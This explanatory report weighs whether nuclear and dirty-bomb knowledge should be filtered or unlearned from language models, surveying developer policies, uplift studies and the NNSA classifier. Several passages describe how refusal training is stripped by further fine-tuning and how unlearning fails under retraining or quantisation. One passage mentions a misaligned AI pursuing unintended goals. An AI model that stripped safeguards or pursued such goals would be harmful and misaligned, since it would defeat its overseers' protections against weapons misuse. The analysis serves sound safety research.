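# Is Nuclear and Radiological Weapons Knowledge Worth Removing from AI Model Weights?

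## Nuclear weapons, dirty bombs and what it means to remove knowledge from a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which is relevant to making weapons. Developers can keep this knowledge out of a model by deleting the relevant documents before training, or remove it afterward by altering the trained model. Research on both methods has dealt mostly with biology. Specialists disagree about whether either method is worthwhile for nuclear weapons and for dirty bombs, which are cruder devices that spread radioactive material.

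Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, and hardly any honest user needs to know how to make one, so a developer has reason to remove that knowledge from a model. But the most dangerous part may never have been there, and much of the rest is ordinary science. Governments keep the most sensitive design data secret, so those data are probably absent from the training text, and a developer without a security clearance might not recognise them if they were present. The underlying physics is in university textbooks, and reactor engineers, hospital physicists and arms-control inspectors depend on it. Even complete instructions would not give anyone a bomb, because a bomb needs fissile material (uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain the chain reaction), which is very hard to get.

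### Two very different weapons

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei or fusing light ones, producing blast, heat and radiation. A radiological dispersal device, commonly called a "dirty bomb", spreads existing radioactive material, typically with a conventional explosive, and involves no nuclear explosion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022) that a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. A nuclear explosion could spread radiation over thousands of square miles, while a dirty bomb could spread it over a few blocks or miles. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the explosive itself would do more harm than the radiation. The main damage would be panic, contaminated property and an expensive clean-up, which is why the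 NRC prefers to call a dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption".

The two also differ in who could plausibly make them. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a report requested by Congress, a US National Academies committee concluded that states control almost all nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise. A terrorist group would therefore need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself. The group might then detonate a stolen weapon or assemble an improvised nuclear device from stolen material. The committee foresaw no imminent attack of either kind, although it thought the number of groups with a motive was probably growing. It judged a dirty bomb more likely, because hospitals and industry use radioactive materials that are easier to obtain than fissile ones. However, the NRC and its partner states administer more than 22,000 licences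 for radioactive materials, and the vast majority cover materials that would be of no use in a dirty bomb.

AI developers usually put nuclear weapons and dirty bombs into one category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). This is convenient for company policies, but a single CBRN score can hide that a model helps with one weapon but not the other.

### Four kinds of knowledge

An effort to build a nuclear weapon has four stages: material, design, manufacture and delivery. There are four kinds of knowledge relevant to these stages, and removing each kind from a model would mean something different.

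Published physics and engineering make up the largest body of relevant knowledge and are the hardest to remove, because so much legitimate work depends on them. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argues for removal in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), but acknowledges that if developers want a model to apply any body of knowledge for good purposes, deleting information will not prevent someone from applying the same knowledge for bad ones.

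Sensitive but public documents, from declassified reports to technical histories, are a more natural target. Officials might wish these documents were not public. The National Academies counted the amount of technical information online among the worrying developments in nuclear terrorism because it could encourage groups to seek material. If a dangerous detail appears in only a few such documents, a developer might be able to find them.

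The third kind is classified data. In the United States, the central category is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's (DOE's) *Restricted Data* entry, following the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes data the government has declassified. On a common reading, it covers all other data that fit the definition from the moment someone produces them, inside or outside the government.

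Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice and that people find hard to write down, so a filter that deletes documents has little of it to delete. A model may still offer some. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) worry that a model may reduce the skill, judgment or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a workable plan. A chatbot is closer to a tutor than to a book because it answers follow-up questions, though it cannot teach manual skill through conversation alone.

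### How knowledge gets into a model, and how developers try to take it out

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of its development. A training program feeds it text and has it predict the next word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. To predict text about chemistry well, the model has to learn some chemistry. Each fact is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so engineers cannot simply find it and delete it.

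Pretraining data filtering deletes chosen documents or passages from the training text before a model learns from them. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to score each document for harmful CBRN content. They discarded every document above a threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest. These models scored lower on a test of hazardous knowledge, with no significant loss elsewhere. The threshold is hard to choose because a stricter one removes more dangerous text but also more harmless science.

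O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology that needs less computation. A keyword list let more than nine in ten documents through without further inspection, and in the two-stage version a classifier examined the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They suspect that filtering suits scientific facts because precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a general tendency such as rudeness can come from almost anywhere. The bigger drawback is that a developer who later finds that the filter missed something, or removed too much, may have to train again. Roger's essay adds that trials on small models are only a partial guide to what a large one will be able to guess from the remaining text.

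Unlearning changes an already trained model. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using it: filtering is difficult, retraining is prohibitively expensive, and developers want to delete one domain while preserving general ability. The standard procedure starts with a "forget set", a collection of text that represents the unwanted knowledge. Developers then train the model further to disrupt its handling of that text, using a second collection to preserve its other abilities.

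Roger and his co-author Aghyad Deeb devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They take a set of unrelated facts that unlearning should have erased, retrain the model on some of them, and check whether it recovers the others. Since the facts are unrelated, any others it recovers must have still been in the weights. No method they tried removed a significant fraction of the information by this standard, and Roger concluded that current unlearning was much closer to training a model to refuse.

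Filtering and successful unlearning both count as weight-level removal because they leave the parameters without the knowledge. Output safeguards leave the knowledge in the model but limit what users can get from it. They include training a model to refuse, running classifiers over conversations, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. The leading nuclear example is a classifier that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and for countering their spread. It identified concerning nuclear-related conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, and Anthropic has applied it to real traffic. Axios noted in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) that the task is hard because a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb-maker may type much the same question.

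These methods differ in whether they still apply once the weights leave the developer's control, either because the developer publishes them (an open-weight model) or because someone steals them. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers and don't go with the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that after release a developer can no longer update the filters, revoke access, watch how people use the model or shut it down. Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has them can remove it with further training.

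Unlearning also stays with the weights when they are copied, but it tends not to last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, reports that the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by an attacker. An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4-bit numbers, a routine way of making it cheaper to run.

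Filtering holds up best because the weights contain no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to supply the missing text. According to the same research agenda, filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but nobody yet understands which kinds of capability it works for. Whether it works for nuclear knowledge is therefore an open question. Filtering also leaves a large gap for knowledge in public documents, because a model can still use information it never learned when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool fetches it, as O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated.

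### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with a model than with the other resources available to them. A model can give excellent instruction and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have helped just as much.

The two differed in the study by Gupta and colleagues. The researchers had 527 people with little or no specialist training write attack plans in one of the four CBRN domains. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only internet search, and others began with search and revised their plans with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

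In the nuclear domain, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 26% of the plans, but access to the model produced material uplift only in the radiological domain. The nuclear result does not cover help with designing a weapon, because participants played a smuggler who had to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. In every domain, the experts judged plans on paper.

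Uplift also depends on who is asking, and Zhang complains that risk assessments routinely omit this. Three kinds of actor matter for nuclear and radiological weapons. A novice has no professional training in the field and usually works alone. An organised non-state group can pool money and skills and may recruit an insider. A state has laboratories, industry and time, and the concern is a government that wants a bomb but does not yet have one.

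*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biological side, argues that AI gives lone actors information and troubleshooting help but that the physical work still limits them, and that groups are better placed to turn information into capability. States may gain the least relative to what they already have, but a modest gain could matter more for them because they have the specialists and facilities to use it. This pattern is probably stronger for nuclear weapons, where states control almost all the material.

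Much of the industry's caution has been about novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Companies have begun to consider states as well. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no outside classifier would screen the conversation.

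### Three positions

Public debate about nuclear knowledge in chatbots intensified in August 2025, when Anthropic announced the NNSA classifier. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismissed the promise behind it as security theatre, arguing that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Experts disagreed about whether the protection was necessary, according to a WIRED article by Matthew Gault that the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2025) excerpted that October. Khlaaf's reasoning applies at least as well to removing knowledge from a model, since developers can't remove what the model never learned.

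One position is that removal adds little, because the real secrets are not in the weights, the rest is public, and a would-be bomb-maker still lacks the material. A second applies Roger's general argument to nuclear weapons and holds that developers should remove the knowledge anyway, because prompting cannot extract what a model's weights do not contain. The third, closest to the work of Anthropic and the NNSA, is to leave the knowledge in for the many people with good reason to use it and focus on catching those who would misuse it.

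## The case that removal adds little

Two arguments support the view that removal adds little, one about secrecy and the other about material and equipment. They rest on different facts and apply to different attackers.

### Secrets a model never saw

The secrecy argument is that a capable physicist trying to build a weapon mainly lacks design data that nuclear states keep classified. Developers train models mostly on public text, which should not contain those data, and a model cannot reproduce data that were not in its training text. Any nuclear knowledge it has came from public sources, where an attacker could find it without the model. Deleting that knowledge would somewhat inconvenience the attacker, and it would also deprive students and reactor engineers of a useful tool.

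Heidy Khlaaf made the core of this argument in October 2025, when she criticised Anthropic's nuclear classifier. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she holds that a large language model is only as good as its training data. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a "magic trick". The comparison fits because a company can always claim success at guarding a secret its model does not have.

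This makes test results hard to interpret. If government specialists question a model about classified design data and get nothing useful back, the model may not have the data or the specialists may have asked the wrong questions, and the result alone cannot show which. Anthropic reported in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the NNSA has assessed Claude models for proliferation risks since April 2024. If those models never had sensitive training data, a clean result would not show that the NNSA's questions could detect such data. Nor would a clean result show a developer that filtering out nuclear documents had made a difference, because the unfiltered model might have passed too.

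However, this argument depends on the secrets being absent from the training text. Leaked or carelessly declassified documents could be in it without anyone at the company noticing.

The secrecy argument also assumes that a model can only reproduce what it has read. Weapon scientists originally worked out much of the classified data from physics and experiment, and a sufficiently capable model might work out some of it again. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, allows for something similar. One threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where this would be dangerous. It currently tests for this ability only in AI research. Such a model would weaken the secrecy argument, but also the case for removal,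 since deleting documents does little good if the model can reconstruct their contents.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a test in which nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects held 42 conversations with a version of the o1 model that had no refusal training, and judged whether it could help someone develop a weapon. The specialists initially rated four conversations as high risk, but further reviewers lowered those ratings, leaving 32 conversations at low risk and 10 at medium. OpenAI also tested the release version on 87 multiple-choice questions about unclassified but potentially sensitive matters, some of which required tacit knowledge, and it answered 70% correctly.

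These results only partly support the sceptics. No conversation kept a high rating, as they would expect if the decisive information was missing. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy then in force, even a medium rating meant meaningfully better help for existing experts in making a known threat. OpenAI reasoned that a model may teach critical information faster than a textbook or search engine, and explain variations more flexibly. A model can therefore make even public information easier to use.

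OpenAI gave the release version an overall rating of low after the model refused every prompt that had led to a medium or high rating. The refusals left the knowledge in the weights. OpenAI also warned that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the DOE's help. The test is now two years old and could not cover the classified knowledge on which the secrecy argument depends.

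### Material that knowledge cannot replace

The argument about materials does not depend on what is in the training data. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so a model that helps with an easier stage changes little while the attacker still cannot complete a harder one, such as getting fissile material or specialised equipment.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material and, once it has it, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is then 1 in 100,000. If a model doubles the group's chance at the second stage, the overall chance rises to 2 in 100,000. A sceptic can fairly call this increase negligible, and a supporter of removal can fairly reply that the chance of losing a city has doubled. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't help the group get the material. That may be wrong for a state trying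 to produce its own, in which case the model would raise the chances at both stages.

OpenAI has used a version of the material argument since 2023. It wrote in that year's framework that giving people with basic training the ability to create CBRN threats would require drastic action. It said this was especially true of biological and chemical threats because their material requirements are "not as onerous". In the o1 system card a year later, OpenAI said it focused on chemical and biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic risk.

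OpenAI gave its fullest recent account in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. It says there that it builds safeguards "principally" against biological and chemical threats, and gives several reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently. The expertise needed to make a working weapon is substantial and classified. Developers also face significant physical barriers, including access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Finally, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI divides CBRN capability into three tiers, and the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats. It has set no separate nuclear threshold for stronger safeguards.

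The passage combines the secrecy and material arguments with a point about measurement, but the measurement point does not support the same conclusion. Outsiders who cannot study a risk properly have reason to be uncertain about it, but no particular reason to think it is small. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it promises to keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and to consult national security officials.

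The 2026 passage takes most of its wording from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) but omits the opening concession that basic information on nuclear weapon design is available in public sources. It mentions only the classified information. A reader could easily conclude that all the relevant knowledge is secret, which OpenAI did not believe a year earlier.

### How company policies have moved

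Two of the three best-known American developers have given nuclear and radiological risks a lower priority in their voluntary policies, and only one has explained why.

In December 2023 OpenAI made chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats one of four "tracked" risk categories. It planned to rate every model from low to critical in each category, and to release only those that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a new group of "research" categories and kept biological and chemical capabilities on the tracked list.

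OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's criteria for tracking a risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria nuclear weapons failed to meet, though it can hardly have been severity. The company's remarks about classified research suggest that measurability was the main problem, and its remarks about physical barriers suggest that it also had doubts about plausibility.

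The downgrade changes what OpenAI commits to do. When a model reaches the "high" threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. For research categories, it commits to working on threat models and better tests. If a model becomes capable of meaningful nuclear or radiological help, the listed response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. Even after the downgrade, OpenAI continued to train its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons.

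Anthropic's change went further. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two CBRN thresholds, both of which covered nuclear and radiological weapons. A model would cross the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It would cross the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example with novel weapon designs. In practice, Anthropic already put biology first. When describing the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its assessment of the potential consequences had led it to focus initially on biological weapons.

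Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, both in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, and in version 3.4, from July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first published under the new policy, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, none of them nuclear. The August report has no nuclear threat model either, judging by the list in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

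Anthropic gives no reason for the omission in the policy's changelog. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained at length why it had restructured its commitments, but did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons. Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, also found no explanation in the new policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

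That guess fits the policy's strict definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. One crude bomb would be terrible but might not meet that definition. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic kept chemical weapons in the policy, and a nuclear explosion in a city could kill far more people than most chemical attacks. The difficulty of getting fissile material would explain the choice better, although Anthropic has not confirmed that this was the reason.

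Anthropic still covers nuclear and radiological threats, along with chemical and biological ones, in a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it introduced shortly before California's AI transparency law took effect in January 2026. It describes this framework as its response to legal requirements and its scaling policy as its own view of best practice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI thus include nuclear risk in the documents they write for regulators but give it less weight when they set their own priorities.

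Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its safety framework, from May 2024, covered biosecurity rather than CBRN as a whole, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. By September 2025, version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* included CBRN as a category of misuse. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, kept it, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The category alone is not evidence of how much Google tests its models for nuclear risks, but the company evidently did not see the same need to narrow its list.

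This history is weak evidence about removal itself, because the policies determine which capabilities a company tests for and when it must add safeguards. A company could drop a nuclear threshold and still filter nuclear documents from its training data. The changes do make developers less likely to pay for nuclear removal, because companies usually build expensive protections for the risks they have promised to control.

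### Why the two arguments can fail separately

Removal adds little against any attacker for whom either argument holds, so its supporters have to show that both arguments fail for the same attacker.

Secrecy of design data and scarcity of fissile material are separate barriers, and often only one of them fails. If classified design data had leaked into a model's training text, secrecy would have failed, but a lone novice who extracted the data would still have no fissile material. A terrorist group that stole such material would have overcome the main physical barrier, but it might still get little from a model that had never seen the design data the group needed. A government that already produces fissile material is in a similar position, though its specialists can make better use of whatever the model does know.

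Both arguments could fail for that government if a model had learned leaked secrets or could work out some of the missing design data. They are also weak when applied to a dirty bomb, which needs neither fissile material nor classified weapon designs. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list together, but almost all the obstacles it describes apply to building a nuclear weapon.

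## The case for removing it anyway

Supporters of removal can accept most of what the sceptics say about secrecy and material, but they would still filter out what they can. Like people who insure their houses, they would accept a small, certain loss to guard against an unlikely but ruinous one.

### What the insurance costs

A nuclear attack could destroy a city, so even a tiny reduction in its probability would be worth a good deal. But however large the loss, this justifies a filter only if there is some reason to think that AI makes an attack more likely and that the filter would partly undo that increase.

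Expert opinion gives some support to the first claim. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and drew three dangers from the interviews, including an increased risk of proliferation and terrorism. However, the report records a range of opinions rather than a consensus, and covers other commercial technologies as well as AI.

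The burden is small mainly for developers who have already built a filter for biology or chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues found that running such a filter need not take much computation. To cover nuclear weapons as well, these developers would add terms to the keyword list and a passage to the classifier's description of harmful content, which would require trivial extra computation.

Labour and lost science would be larger burdens. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to test their classifiers, so they had language models write harmful and harmless examples. Doing the same for nuclear weapons could create legal problems in the United States, because the examples might count as Restricted Data. A developer would need the government's help to build a precise filter. Without that help, the developer would have to use a rough one that deletes text about nuclear weapons by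 topic, along with some harmless history and engineering.

The advantage of a rough topic filter is that it could delete a leaked design document along with everything else on the topic, without anyone having to recognise it as secret. Khlaaf objects that developers cannot remove what a model never learned, but developers rarely know everything in a collection of trillions of words, so they may not know whether it contains such a document.

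### Protection that stays with the weights

Output safeguards fail in ways that removal does not. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI further trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, ran a similar test on its Inkling models and concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard once a model is public.

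Developers can correct a hosted model after release, but not an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

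The effect of filtering stays with a model's weights, and a developer can strengthen it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed a topic while pretraining a model on filtered text, which made the topic harder to retrain into the model than filtering alone did. Their experiments used medical knowledge, so the result may not hold for physics.

Supporters can also answer the material argument by noting that governments control nearly all fissile material today but may not keep that control. If a nuclear-armed state collapsed in twenty years, other governments could try to secure its stockpile, but they could not collect every copy of a model released in 2026. The model would be primitive by then, which limits the danger, but it would still contain any weapons knowledge its developer had not removed.

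The history of export controls gives this argument some support. They have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026). This is a reason to act before release, while the developer still has control, but it is equally a reason to trust the controls on material more than any control on information, as the sceptics do.

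Supporters face a harder problem because a filter affects only the model it is applied to. An attacker can choose the most helpful model available, so one unfiltered competitor can undo much of the benefit. Developers already think this way about their own releases. Thinking Machines, for example, judged Inkling safe to publish largely because it added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models. If every developer used that test to decide whether to filter, none would have much reason to be the first to do it.

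A filter shared among developers would address the problem of people turning to unfiltered models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends shared filters to keep weapons-relevant content out of training data, but only in its discussion of biological and chemical security. Until nuclear weapons get similar treatment, a single developer's filter matters most when its model is clearly more capable than the unfiltered alternatives.

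### Roger's argument applied to nuclear knowledge

Fabien Roger makes the general case for removal in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, using biology rather than nuclear weapons as the main example. Roger accepts that removal would help against human misuse, but is mainly concerned with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. An AI that knows no biology would find it hard to threaten people with a biological weapon. Developers could also check fairly easily that the knowledge is gone, which is harder with other ways of restricting what an AI knows.

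The argument depends on how hard the missing information is to rediscover. Roger lists virology among the subjects a model could not easily work out from scratch. However, a model could probably rediscover known types of software vulnerability given enough time to think. Roger would still remove knowledge of them, provided developers at least monitor the model's written reasoning, where an attempt at rediscovery might show up.

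Thinking Machines hypothesizes that biology suits removal because much biological knowledge consists of specific empirical findings, such as protocols and experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents and could not infer by general reasoning. The company concedes that a capable model might still reconstruct what a filter removed.

Nuclear knowledge only partly fits this description. Much of the physics follows from general principles that no developer would delete, so a strong model could reconstruct it. The engineering is closer to biology because it depends more on measurement and trial, but governments classify the most important results. Roger's condition about monitoring is a serious problem for the knowledge that a model could reconstruct. Nobody monitors a model that an attacker has downloaded, and that is the situation where supporters most want removal to help.

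Removal also has to spare what legitimate users need. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole scientific domains than for niche topics. A developer would therefore have to choose between deleting most of nuclear science, including what those users need, and deleting only the weapons material, which may not work as well. To avoid this choice, Roger suggests training a basic model without the specialised knowledge, then adding it to versions for particular uses. A reactor company could have the fuller version, though someone would have to decide who else qualifies and keep that version's weights secure.

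Checking the removal is also harder. Roger and Deeb's retraining test works only if learning one deleted fact doesn't help the model guess another. Dates of birth meet this requirement, but facts in physics often don't, because many of them follow from the same equations. A model that had lost these facts might rederive some during the test, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they had never been removed.

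Roger's argument therefore applies to a fairly narrow part of nuclear knowledge, the specific technical findings that appear in a few public documents, that a model could not easily infer, and that few honest users need. Removing these findings would stop the model from supplying them to someone who does not know they exist.

### What developers actually filter

Few developers say that they filter nuclear content, and none of the open-weight releases below shows that its filter works on it.

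Chen and colleagues come closest, since their stated target was the whole of CBRN. When they read samples of what their classifier had flagged, they found the kind of content they wanted to remove. But they built their harmful test documents from questions in WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and used the same test to measure what knowledge the filtered models had lost. The harmless questions they chose as most at risk from excessive filtering also came from chemistry and biology. Their filter may have removed a lot of nuclear text, but the experiment could not have detected this, or any damage to nuclear science.

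The filter was also only an experiment, and Chen and colleagues do not name any released Claude model that uses it. The one safeguard Anthropic has built specifically for nuclear weapons, the NNSA classifier, does not change the training data.

OpenAI has filtered CBRN content from the training data of models it has released. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists CBRN among the filtered hazards, alongside violence and hateful content, but does not break the category down by weapon. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI reused these filters for its open-weight models and describes the filtering as aimed "especially" at hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

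The rest of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss had the same emphasis. Wallace and colleagues report that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by about half, and mention no equivalent for nuclear science. They retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had moved nuclear risks off its list of tracked categories four months earlier. The CBRN filters may well catch nuclear text, but OpenAI has published no evidence of how much.

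Other open-weight developers are vaguer still:

- **Gemma 3.** Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. The accompanying list of harms includes dangerous or malicious content, but does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Inkling.** Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) allows that filtering may serve "safety or other objectives", without naming any. The company did test the model for CBRN risks, including versions with their refusals suppressed.
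- **Beam.** Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The company plans filters for individual harms in future models. Its four categories of systemic risk are biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

A developer that doesn't mention filtering may still have filtered its data, since Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit basic facts such as how much data a filter removed. The sample is also small and Western, while many leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, are Chinese.

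Some developers have deliberately left nuclear weapons out of their safety tests. The safety assessment for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, uses a scenario in which a moderately sophisticated attacker makes a weapon at home. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) excludes nuclear weapons from this scenario because their components are so difficult to obtain and assemble. It adds that such tests matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. The same material argument has shaped what a developer tests before releasing weights that it cannot take back.

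### Could a nuclear filter do harm?

A nuclear filter might not be worth adding even if it takes little effort. It could make people careless by giving them false assurance, and it could draw effort away from biology, where the case for removal is stronger.

The CBRN label already makes false assurance likely. Amazon (2026), for example, assessed its Nova 2.0 Lite model against a threshold for CBRN weapons as a whole. It combined automated tests with uplift studies on people, but its test of hazardous knowledge consisted of 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions from WMDP. Someone who read only that a model had done well on "CBRN knowledge" would naturally assume that the test covered nuclear weapons. A developer that announced a CBRN filter after checking it only with such a test would encourage the same mistake.

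Developers could solve most of this by reporting results for each type of weapon and saying where they have none. It would be worse if a company relaxed its monitoring of nuclear conversations because it believed the filter had dealt with the problem. A user can still supply a missing document, so the filter doesn't justify less monitoring.

Nuclear filtering competes with biological filtering less than it seems to, because the two need mostly different experts. A weapons physicist at the NNSA would be of little use in designing a virology filter. The two efforts compete mainly for engineers' time and for the amount of useful science a company is willing to lose. If a developer has to choose, biology should come first, because its dangerous details are harder to reconstruct and its materials are easier to get. A developer that already has a biological filter can add a rough nuclear one without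 making that choice. A precise nuclear filter would cost much more because it needs cleared specialists and new tests, and the insurance argument cannot justify that cost without evidence that the filter would work.

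## The case for leaving the knowledge in and guarding its use

Supporters of the third position would leave nuclear knowledge in the model, monitor how people use it, and step in when a conversation suggests that someone is trying to build a bomb. They think most of this knowledge is dangerous only if the person using it wants a weapon, so it is too early to judge the danger when filtering training documents, before anyone has asked the model a question.

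### Why judge the conversation

The main argument is that civilian and military nuclear science largely overlap. Anthropic opened its account of the NNSA classifier by noting that the physics that powers a reactor can also serve a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, expects advanced AI to help nuclear plants predict when equipment will need maintenance and to improve medical imaging (*Research Update*, 2026). Filtering a chatbot's training data would not affect the specialised systems used for some of that work, but engineers, doctors and their students use chatbots too.

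Arms control is a harder case because inspectors may ask a model some of the same questions as a government's weapons engineers. To tell whether that government is secretly working on a bomb, an inspector has to know what such work looks like. A filter cannot treat the two groups differently, but a monitoring system can at least check the rest of the conversation and the account it comes from, and the developer can exempt users it has vetted. Anthropic already has a version of this for chemistry and biology. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, lists controls on who may be exempted from its classifiers.

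Monitoring can also catch what a document filter would miss. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with nuclear security specialists, who worried that a model could gather scattered public information about a nuclear site and infer its weak points. The Forum reports that nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself can be hard to identify. A filter that examines one document at a time might find nothing to delete, but a request to put the pieces together would appear in the conversation. The workshops covered theft and sabotage at civilian sites and deliberately avoided weapon design. The argument is weaker for design, where a single technical document may matter a lot.

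A developer can both filter and monitor, so the benefits of monitoring are not in themselves a reason to keep the knowledge. The third position also requires the judgement that, with good monitoring in place, removal would add too little protection to justify deleting useful science. That judgement depends on how good the monitoring is, and for nuclear weapons, almost all the published evidence concerns one classifier.

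### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

The work began with red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. In October 2024, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

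The NNSA then drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a possible attempt to develop a weapon from a discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, so they could use the government's judgement about which conversations were worrying without learning the secrets behind it.

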